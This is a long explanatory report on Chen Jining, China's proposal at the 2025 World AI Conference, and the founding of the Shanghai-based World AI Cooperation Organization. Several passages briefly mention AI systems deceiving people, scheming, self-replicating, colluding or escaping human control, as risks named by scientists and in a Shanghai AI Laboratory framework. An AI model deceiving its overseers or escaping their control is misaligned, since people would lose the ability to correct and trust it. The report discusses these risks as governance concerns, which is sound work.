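# Chen Jining at the 2025 World AI Conference and Shanghai as host of the World AI Cooperation Organization

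## The 2025 conference and China's proposal

On 26 July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a proposal for a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found WAICO, with its seat in Shanghai, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chen Jining, who led the Communist Party in Shanghai throughout this period, also spoke about AI safety and global governance in the week of the proposal, at a separate meeting with foreign guests. The official account of the opening ceremony mentions him only in its last line, as one of two officials who took part.

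The World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai has hosted every year since 2018, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025), a Chinese news report, lists ten organisers of the 2025 edition: the city government, the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and industry, the national planning commission, the agencies that supervise state-owned companies and the internet, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Association for Science and Technology. Nine of the ten are national bodies, so an announcement at WAIC does not necessarily come from the Shanghai government.

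The diplomatic half of the conference is fairly new. In 2024 the organisers gave the event a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and Li opened it. No official of that rank had attended before, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a recap by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group whose staff attended in 2025. Li returned in 2025, and President Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in July 2026, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026).

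### Who speaks for China and who for Shanghai

The Communist Party and the Chinese state have parallel hierarchies, and the Party official is the senior one at each level. Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng in July 2025, heads the city government. The Party secretary ranks above the mayor and heads the Party committee that directs the city government. The premier heads the State Council, the national government.

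Chen became Party secretary of Shanghai in 2022. He had earlier been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing (Lin, *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation*, 2026). The Shanghai post has traditionally been a stepping stone to the top leadership, and Li Qiang held it before he became premier (ABC News, *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining*, 2026). Its holder usually sits on the Politburo, the Party's leadership body. Chen was a member, so Concordia AI described him in 2025 as one of the top 24 officials in China.

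Chen has since lost his post as Shanghai Party chief. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that the Party's discipline commission and its state counterpart were investigating him for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws" (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). The notice gave no details and did not connect the case with AI or the conference. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, admitted having no idea what was behind it. Chen is the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall from power. The Party's Central Committee has appointed Zhang Guoqing to replace him in Shanghai, according to a Xinhua notice of 7 December, *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing to concurrently serve as Shanghai Party chief* (2026).

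Despite Chen's rank, the division of labour that week suggests that his words in 2025 were not statements of national policy. Li made the proposal "on behalf of the Chinese government", as Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu put it the same afternoon. Ma then invited other countries to help prepare the organization. Gong told the foreign delegations how Shanghai develops and governs AI, and an executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, opened a session on AI safety. Chen could speak for the city with more authority than Gong or Wu, and a Politburo member is unlikely to stray from the national line, but an offer to foreign governments was for the premier and the foreign ministry to make.

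### Li's speech

The government published an official summary of Li's speech instead of the full text, and Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the summary into English on the day of the speech. In the summary, Li makes two general claims. The first is that AI should be an international public good, which in Chinese official usage means roughly something that all countries can use and benefit from. The second is that humans should harness and direct AI however it develops. This second claim is the closest the summary comes to addressing loss of control, the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop, and Li does not explain there how people would keep control.

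Li then made three suggestions. First, countries should spread existing AI more widely, and China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South (developing countries, among which China counts itself). Second, countries should do more research together, and China would put more effort into open source. (Chinese officials call an AI model open-source if anyone may download and run its trained weights, even if its code and data are not public.) Third, countries should agree on a framework and rules for AI as soon as possible. Li gave the new organization one sentence, at the end of this third suggestion.

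Press reports of Li's speech contain sharper remarks and more specific risks, none of which appear in the readout. Reuters' *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained of a shortage of AI chips and of restrictions on the exchange of talent. AFP's account, in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), quotes him criticising "technological monopolies, controls and blockage". He did not name the United States, but it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and few listeners can have missed the reference. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) lists the risks of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), deepfakes and AI proliferation.

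The readout therefore reliably shows what the government wanted on record but conveys the tone in the hall poorly. It may leave out little about safety. Concordia AI confirmed that the full remarks covered some topics in more depth, but judged that Li's main messages were very similar to his 2024 speech, and found few updates on China's position on AI safety in the official summary.

### The proposal as it stood that week

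Most of what anyone knew about the organization in July 2025 came from Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, a speech to the High-Level Meeting a few hours after Li's. Ma set out three aims:

- Cooperation on innovation. The organization would match suppliers of AI with those who need it, and would lower barriers to the movement of "production factors" between countries, a term that in Chinese economic policy covers capital, labour, technology and data.
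- Inclusive development. It would help countries of the Global South with capacity building, meaning the computing power, data, training and skills to use and govern AI. Here Ma tied it to a resolution on the subject that China had proposed and the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus.
- Joint governance. It would coordinate countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and so "gradually form" a framework with broad support.

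Li had set out much the same aims a year earlier. In the foreign ministry's readout of his 2024 speech, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), he urges countries to deepen innovation cooperation, promote inclusive development and strengthen collaborative governance. Ma's headings are nearly the same as those in the readout. China Daily's *Political Lens* (2025) shows that the ministry also announced these themes as the agenda of the 2025 conference the day before it opened. Officials seem to have attached an institution to an existing set of aims, which would help explain why the aims include so little detail about what the institution would do.

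In 2024 the purpose of joint governance was to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". In Ma's version, the purpose is for AI to develop in line with the advancement of human civilization. Ma spoke of safety and controllability elsewhere in his remarks, as a goal of the Action Plan that the conference released the same day, but none of the organization's three aims includes the word "safety". The omission might be an accident of drafting, but it fits a body whose sponsors were thinking mainly about access to AI and trade in it.

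Li himself probably did not name Shanghai as the seat. Neither the readout that Geopolitechs translated nor Xinhua's English news report of the speech, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), mentions a seat. The city appears in a separate Xinhua notice, *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), which cites unnamed "sources involved in the matter" and says that China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai. Concordia AI, which had people in the room, also attributes the seat to this follow-up in official media and not to Li. Some coverage gives the impression that Li named the city. A caption in CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) describes him as proposing the body "with its potential headquarters in Shanghai", and Geopolitechs combined the proposal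 and the seat in its introduction.

It was Ma who told the meeting that China was "currently considering" Shanghai as the organization's seat, to make use of the lead in AI that China, "especially Shanghai", already had. A later Reuters story, carried by Dawn, also cites Ma as its source for the seat. The notice matches Ma's remarks aim by aim, so both presumably come from one foreign ministry text. Without a transcript of Li's speech, a passing mention of Shanghai can't be ruled out, but the documents suggest that the premier proposed the organization and the ministry raised Shanghai as a possible seat.

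Neither Ma nor Xinhua's sources gave a timetable, a budget, or any rules on membership and voting. Ma promised to discuss "relevant arrangements" with interested countries, to respect national sovereignty, and to complement the work of the UN, which would remain the main channel for AI governance. Concordia AI concluded that planning was at an early stage and that too few details were public to judge what effect the body would have. Even the English name was unsettled, with Xinhua writing "global AI cooperation organization" and Ma already using WAICO.

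### The Action Plan

The conference's longer document was the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English that night. Most of its 13 points are about building AI and spreading its use, including infrastructure, data, energy, and adoption in industry and public services. None of the 13 mentions the organization Li had proposed that morning.

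Point 5 calls for cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable" platforms to host them, and freer sharing of technical documentation, so that newcomers face lower costs and developers do not duplicate each other's work. It also calls for an open-source compliance system and technical safety guidelines for the communities. However, it does not mention model weights, whose release makes a model open-source in the Chinese sense, and it promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology without defining what is sensitive, so a government could agree to all of it and still keep its best models closed.

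Point 10 is the one on safety. It covers:

- risk assessment, with a system for testing AI and different levels of control for different levels of risk;
- shared information about threats, and emergency response;
- more research spending on making AI safer and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs;
- ways to trace AI services, so as to prevent misuse.

Point 10 covers a respectable list of topics, and Concordia AI read the plan as a strong signal of support for international safety measures such as joint testing. The day before WAIC opened, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, issued the "Shanghai Consensus". It warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Point 10 does not mention deception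 or escape, and it sets no red lines or other limits on what developers may build.

Point 11 calls the UN "the main channel" and asks countries to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that the UN adopted in 2024. It also supports an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the UN was still preparing at the time. It makes all of this conditional on respect for national sovereignty and for differences in development, as Chinese statements on the subject regularly do.

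The plan's backing is not entirely clear. Huanqiu reported that the foreign ministry released it. China Daily wrote that the conference adopted it, and Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to its adoption, but the published text lists no signatories. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued under the WAIC name, not directly by the central government, and that no agency was responsible for carrying it out. The plan is best read as a statement of what China would like others to agree to.

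Many reporters contrasted China's proposal with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, three days before the conference opened. The American plan promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". AFP and Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, contrasted China's call for global rules with the United States' cuts to its own. The two countries had already differed in February, when the United States and Britain refused to sign an appeal for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris and China signed it.

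The contrast is accurate but incomplete, because the two plans overlap a good deal. Geopolitechs compared them and found that both promote innovation, infrastructure and an open ecosystem for developers. It stressed that they differ over who should set the world's standards, a role the American plan reserves for the United States and the Chinese plan assigns to the UN. Li's complaints about chips suggest that the two countries also disagree over who gets the hardware, and nothing in the Action Plan would oblige Washington to sell any.

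## What Chen Jining said, and what Shanghai offered as host

Chen probably did not give a speech at the opening ceremony of the 2025 conference. No text or summary of one has turned up. City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025), a Shanghai press report, lists the speakers as Li Qiang, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (by video), a French presidential envoy, the head of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and Geoffrey Hinton. Local reporters are unlikely to have overlooked a speech by the city's most powerful official.

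He probably did not preside either. He did preside in 2026, and the foreign ministry gave that fact its own line in its readout, Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). In the 2025 readout that Geopolitechs translated, Chen only takes part. (The 2026 readout contains no words of his, although whoever presides over a ceremony has to say something, if only to introduce the president.)

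Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025) lists the city leaders' international meetings from 21 to 27 July. Its only entry for Chen is a meeting with Hinton and other experts on 24 July. But the list omits Mayor Gong Zheng's remarks to foreign delegations at the conference, so it can't settle who spoke there. The Shanghai dailies from that weekend may still show that Chen gave a brief welcome. The city did release its own declaration on global AI governance at the 2024 conference, as Jin and Qian reported in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (2024).

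### The meeting on 24 July

Chen's known remarks from that week all come from his meeting with Hinton, two days before the opening. The other guests included Andrew Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft and formerly its chief research and strategy officer.

According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and encouraged the experts to pool their knowledge through WAIC. He said the goal was a robust governance framework that would steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". Concordia AI quotes him at more length, apparently from the Chinese version. In that quotation, he describes Shanghai as "coordinating development with safety" and promoting "scientific innovation alongside safety governance".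 He also says he would like his guests to help build a global framework. The English summary omits the word "global" from its sentence about the framework.

Nearly all of this is standard Party language. In *Governance Events* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), a translated magazine article, an unnamed "leading official" of the Shanghai Party committee, who may well be Chen, uses much the same words. The translation uses "security" where Concordia AI uses "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. According to Xinhua, the founding agreement of July 2026 also states the purpose of keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. So Chen's remarks match national policy and reveal little about his own views.

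A promise to coordinate development with safety does not settle which takes priority when the two conflict. Chen could have made that promise and then either allowed or stopped a Shanghai company's release of a model that had failed a safety test.

The guests agreed that AI's "opportunities come with challenges" and that progress "must be balanced with safety", and they called for global cooperation. They also praised Shanghai's innovation, AI industry and governance mechanisms. The praise shouldn't count for much as an assessment, because it came from polite visitors and the hosts recorded it.

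Neither version of the readout names a specific risk, though Hinton very likely had some in mind. Geopolitechs reported that he had arrived in Shanghai on 22 July for talks among scientists about AI systems that deceive people. He and Yao both signed the Shanghai Consensus that came out of those talks. Concordia AI thought he had probably discussed risks such as loss of control with the officials he met. A few days later he met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and the official summary of that meeting was more pointed than Shanghai's, reporting that he said AI "must remain under human control".

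Chen may have heard the argument before from Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Zheng warned at the conference that an AI system in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. If he told the Politburo the same thing, Chen presumably heard it. There is no record of what Chen thought of it, or of anything Hinton told him.

### Open source

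Chen does not seem to be on record about open-source models. It is easy to think he is, because Li, the conference organisers and the Shanghai government all promoted open source, and Chen often talks about openness in a different sense.

Li's pledge to put more effort into open source was a national one. At the same ceremony, the organisers launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the initiative is meant to narrow digital divides by getting the world's open-source developers to build and govern AI together while respecting intellectual property. Huanqiu attributes the initiative only to the conference, although it names the agencies behind several other releases there, such as the weather service for a disaster-warning system. Neither the Shanghai government's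 account nor Huanqiu's mentions Chen.

Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) also lists an "implementation plan for strengthening the open-source system" among the city's AI policies, alongside plans for cloud computing, robotics and manufacturing. As Party secretary, Chen presumably had no objection to the plan, but that does not amount to a public statement about releasing model weights.

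On 12 September 2025, Chen visited the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a school for AI researchers that the city runs with the Ministry of Education. He urged it to build "open systems", according to Xinmin Evening News's *加快培育一批“顶梁柱”科技人才* (2025). This is the remark most likely to mislead. He explained that he meant an open way of running the school, an open environment for talent, and open platforms for innovation. In practice this meant sharing resources and staff with partner universities, working closely with companies, and recruiting young scientists more actively.

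A separate story on the same newspaper page covers open-source software from the institute, including a framework for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) that runs on chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. The reporter presents open source as a way to break foreign monopolies. Chen says nothing about the software in either story.

He returned to the institute on 5 August and 11 September 2026 and again asked for an open ecosystem. Neither the business outlet Yicai's report of the first visit, *围绕贯彻落实十二届市委九次全会精神* (2026), nor the Shanghai Municipal Government's account of the second, *加快向全球顶尖的人工智能学院进发* (2026), mentions open-source models.

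Chen's silence on open models may mean very little. Xi endorsed open source in his July 2026 keynote, with Chen presiding, and a Party secretary doesn't need to repeat every national policy. But in 2025 Chen told the institute to base its work on national interests and national security, and an official with those priorities could have reservations about giving away the best models. Citing him as either a supporter or a sceptic of open models would therefore be a guess.

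### What the city brings as host

In April 2025, Xi visited an incubator for large-model companies in Shanghai's Xuhui District and urged the city to try to lead in every aspect of AI development and governance, as an example to other regions. That gives the city's Party secretary a strong reason to want an international organization there, because it would be visible progress on governance, which is otherwise hard to show.

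Development is easier to measure. According to the magazine article published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Shanghai has nearly 10 percent of China's computing capacity for AI and about a third of its AI specialists. The city's 394 larger AI companies produced more than 637 billion yuan in output in 2025. Shanghai gives out 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power, and it has built a platform with 10,000 terabytes of training data. WAICO would help poorer countries obtain computing power and data, among other things, so the city has something relevant to share. However, it built most of this for companies, and it is unclear whether a ministry in Laos, one of the founding members, could use any of it.

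The city also has a growing number of governance bodies. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University, was launched at the same opening ceremony where Li proposed WAICO. It is meant to build capacity, coordinate policy, and contribute to global rules and standards. That is very close to what Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would do, and the Shanghai Municipal Government did not explain in its summary how the two relate. A reasonable guess is that the Center does research and training while WAICO deals with governments.

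By July 2026 Shanghai also hosted a centre of excellence for a global alliance on industrial AI and a centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, according to People's Daily's *从上海，读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026). Gao Qiqi, a Fudan professor and research fellow at the Center, makes a broader case for the city in Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026), noting that the BRICS countries' New Development Bank already has its headquarters there and that Shanghai issued China's first provincial-level legislation on AI in 2022. Gao works for one of the bodies involved and is hardly neutral, but both points are relevant because they show that the city has housed an intergovernmental organization before and has some experience of writing AI rules.

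For AI safety, the strongest thing Shanghai has is probably Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety has to improve in proportion to capability. (The name suggests a line on a graph with one on each axis.) At the 2025 conference the laboratory presented a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines, and warning indicators that come before them, for:

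- cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, without control;
- deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

An accompanying technical report tested 18 leading models against these lines. Concordia AI, which described the framework, co-wrote it and so has a stake in its reputation. Still, the framework covers the dangers that worried Hinton and the other scientists, in far more detail than any Shanghai official did that week.

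Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor, made the strongest statement on AI safety of any of the officials, though it was still modest. Opening a three-hour session on the subject, Wu said global consensus was urgently needed and called safety a shared international challenge that requires a coordinated response. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, also spoke at the session and named the use of advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a specific danger.

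Mayor Gong spoke to a ministerial meeting of more than 30 countries and international organizations, but Concordia AI reports only the subject of his remarks. He also sought investment that week. On 22 July he encouraged the chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's management committee to expand in Shanghai and work with the city's companies in AI and other fields, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government.

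Business is a large part of what Shanghai gains from hosting. The 2026 conference brought in 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Chen Jie, a vice mayor, called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI and one of the largest gatherings in the field.

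### Chen on hosting WAICO

Chen made his clearest statement about WAICO on 25 August 2026, almost six weeks after the signing, while chairing a study session for the Shanghai Party committee's leadership. Zhou Bowen gave the lecture. According to Yicai's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026), Chen told the city's officials to serve and support the organization as it set up and began to operate, and to help it play its role.

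Chen's remark about WAICO was one clause in a long speech on six areas of work, starting with basic research and industrial uses of AI. It came at the end of the sixth, after an instruction to keep running the annual conference well. Yicai reported nothing about premises, money or staff. Chen was speaking to his own subordinates, so this was an order to the city's administration, not an offer to member states.

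The fifth area was safety, on which Chen was more concrete than he had been with Hinton, though he still named no particular danger. He called for research on key safety technologies, regulation that varies with the type and level of risk, and faster work on standards for testing AI.

These points follow a plan to make Shanghai a hub for AI development and governance, which the city's Party committee had adopted on 24 July 2026. Chen presented the draft and spoke, according to the committee's resolution, published by Yicai as *十二届上海市委九次全会决议* (2026). The resolution calls for better testing, stronger safety supervision and a role in global governance, but it does not mention WAICO by name.

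Zhao Caijing, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, describes the plan's safety measures in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026), an article for a Shanghai Party newsletter. The measures include safety indicators for large models and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), systems for early warning and emergency response, and research on value alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match people's). Zhao acknowledges that developers do not fully determine how large models behave, and lists amplified bias, misleading information and conflicts of values as the resulting risks. These are milder than the risks in the laboratory's framework.

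Zhao and Gao both suggest ways for Shanghai to use WAICO's presence. Zhao would like the city to work towards countries accepting each other's safety tests and sharing information about risks. Gao proposes a city task force on global AI governance, which would work on training for developing countries, cross-border data flows and mutual recognition of algorithm filings (the registrations that Chinese regulators require). These are scholars' proposals, not city policy. If Shanghai adopted them, it would offer the organization technical work as well as a headquarters.

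Zhang Guoqing has since replaced Chen as Party secretary, so Zhang is now responsible for carrying out the instruction to support WAICO. The whole committee decided on the plan, so it presumably still stands.

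## The case for the organization, and how it was founded

The case for WAICO is mainly about fairness. Its supporters think that a few countries and companies are deciding how the world will use AI, that the rest are falling behind, and that a new organization could help with both problems. Chinese leaders and their guests made different parts of this argument in several speeches in Shanghai in 2025 and 2026.

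### The supporters' argument

At the 2026 conference, the day after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table, Xinhua reported. Premier Li Qiang had made much the same complaint a year earlier when he warned about an "exclusive game."

Very few countries have companies that can build the strongest models, so the complaint is hard to dispute. It is a reason to want some global forum, but the UN already gives every country a seat. China says WAICO would complement the UN, so the case for a separate body depends on WAICO doing practical work that the UN doesn't.

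That work is mostly about access to AI. *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu presented the proposal as a response to calls from the Global South to close the gap in digital technology and AI. President Xi Jinping used stronger language in his July 2026 keynote, asking countries to help the Global South with capacity building and to avoid creating "new historical injustice in AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout. He presumably had in mind the countries that missed out on earlier industrial revolutions or suffered from them.

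On this view, unequal access is itself a harm, so a perfectly safe AI system that only rich countries could afford would still be a failure of governance. This helps explain why Chinese officials discuss training courses and computing power as matters of governance, while other governments might call them development aid.

Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Like Li Qiang's remarks about chips, this looks aimed at American export controls, which Chinese officials seem to regard as one cause of the gap. Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, according to the state media report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026).

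The last part of the case is that countries can do more by pooling what they have. Ma expected the organization to be a platform for joint innovation, and Xi wanted countries to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards. A small country might gain by adopting a common standard instead of writing its own, or by sending its officials on a course that another member already runs.

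Supporters can point to projects that already exist. Cao lists several:

- In Brazil, a model from China's State Grid helps to run and maintain the electricity network.
- After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, rescuers had a translation system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- South Africa's passenger rail agency uses Huawei's AI equipment to protect its tracks.

These are decent evidence that Chinese AI is useful abroad, but weaker evidence for a new organization, because all three went ahead without one. China's open-source models also spread without one, and people had downloaded them more than 10 billion times by July 2026. A better argument would be that poorer countries struggle to find, judge and pay for such projects on their own. Matching suppliers with users, one of the organization's original aims, would at least help them find projects.

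Xi also promised that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over the next five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings. These are China's own pledges, and the readout does not make them conditional on joining WAICO. The training is modest in scale, averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

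The official case for choosing Shanghai is thin. Ma pointed only to its lead in AI, and the Chinese accounts of the signing name the city as the seat without explaining why. Still, the choice is not surprising, because China was the sponsor and Shanghai already hosted the annual conference where the foreign officials met.

### From proposal to signature

The first step towards an agreement came in July 2025, when Ma offered to discuss arrangements with any country willing to join. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists his potential audience at the conference, which included ministerial-level officials, UN Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who heads the New Development Bank. According to the same account, participants praised the proposal and hoped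 the organization would start work soon, but it does not identify them.

Xi first put the proposal to a multilateral summit on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said he hoped the organization would supply public goods in AI through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards, and that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair".

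By 17 June 2026, a month before the signing, China was stepping up preparations and still inviting all parties to join. Fudan University's account of the preparations mentions no drafting rounds or negotiating conference. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced that it would be a member before the signing.

It is hard to tell how much the other governments shaped the agreement. They seem to have changed little in its aims, since the text includes Xi's "beneficial, safe and fair" and a formula about consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits that Ma had used in July 2025. But governments often let a sponsor keep its preferred phrases and bargain over votes and money instead, and the official summaries would not show changes of that kind.

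Governments signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the proposal. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. Xi announced the next morning that the organization had "come into being", although governments still had to approve the agreement at home.

### What the agreement covers

According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, and to keep AI's development orderly and beneficial.

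On 19 July, Xinhua listed the subjects of the agreement: the organization's purposes, principles and functions, its structure, its decision-making procedures and its membership rules. It did not report the terms themselves. Members are to respect each other's "sovereign equality" and build the organization through consultation. This might mean equal votes or decisions by consensus, but not necessarily, since the UN Charter also affirms sovereign equality and gives five countries a veto in the Security Council.

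Xinhua's list does not include funding, how many ratifications would bring the agreement into force, or China's obligations as host. The agreement may well cover the first two, but host countries often settle matters such as premises and diplomatic immunity in a separate treaty.

Governments considering membership also receive two assurances, according to Xinhua's report. Joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, which would matter to any government that also wants American chips or models. Membership also will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording leaves room for necessary constraints, but an organization that planned to restrict what its members build would be unlikely to advertise itself this way.

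WAICO will work in three areas, according to the same report:

- Capacity building, which comes first as the priority. It includes policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
- Matching supply with demand. This includes industrial cooperation, shared open-source projects, and help for countries to use AI across their economies.
- Support for the UN, including work on the Global Digital Compact and on the UN's development goals.

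These are Ma's three aims from 2025, with some changes. Capacity building is now first instead of second. The governance item now emphasises support for the UN and omits the coordination of rules and technical standards. That omission may only be the result of summarising, because *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among the organization's main functions. The RCC does not say whether it took its list from the agreement.

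The RCC also lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" among WAICO's objectives, but none of the three areas of work Xinhua describes is about safety. Neither account mentions testing models, reporting accidents or limiting dangerous systems. In his keynote, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control". However, he addressed this to countries in general and did not give WAICO any part in it.

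### The signatories

The organization had 29 founders, while 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference the next day, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

The list of founders is public only in part. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named five signatories besides China, and the RCC named six of its own members, two of which were already on the ministry's list. Stan, following Reuters, named countries in Europe and Latin America and gave only totals for Africa and Asia. Together, these accounts identify 14 of the 29:

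| Region | Named signatories on 16 July 2026 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | none |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | none |
| Africa | none | 10 |

(The figures add up to 29 if Reuters' total of 12 Asian countries leaves out China.)

Sources also differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential office. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, in *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026).

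Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so countries that missed the ceremony could evidently still become founding members.

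### What supporters hope to gain

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. His minister of artificial intelligence, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the agreement.

Tokayev seems to want more from AI governance than the agreement's sponsors have described. He said in his speech that it should cover the whole chain from semiconductors and data centres to ethics and education, according to the Kazakh newspaper Vremya's *Токаев выступил на Всемирной конференции по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). He also wants countries to use AI for early warning of conflicts and for preventive diplomacy. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Токаев призвал создать международную платформу по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that he called for an international platform for regulating AI and warned that AI's abilities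 are growing faster than people's collective capacity to understand and regulate it. If he meant WAICO, he was hoping for a regulator, but Xinhua's report two days later described a platform for exchange and cooperation.

Russia seems interested partly because of its relationship with China. Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives the official purpose as high-tech cooperation and preventing digital inequality, which the race to develop AI could worsen. But Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, has described AI as a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. The RCC, several of whose members signed, hopes for balanced rules that reflect the interests of both the technological leaders and countries still building up their digital capacity.

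Guterres was friendly but more careful. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023. That describes the organization as a continuation of Chinese policy and is not an appeal for countries to join. The Chinese readout goes further, reporting a hope and belief that WAICO will play an important role. But it combines the remarks of Guterres, Tokayev and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand in one paraphrase, so it doesn't show which of them said this.

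Not everyone who agrees with the argument supports the organization. At the 2025 conference, Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, called for a strong and inclusive global framework. Cao reported that she also spoke positively of China's role, but France is not among the European signatories.

### Where the organization stood in December 2026

China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published the same day. Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the ratification showed China's commitment to setting up the organization, and invited more countries to join. He still referred to preparations, and promised to push for the organization to start operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the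 Global South.

Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). The decree requires the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

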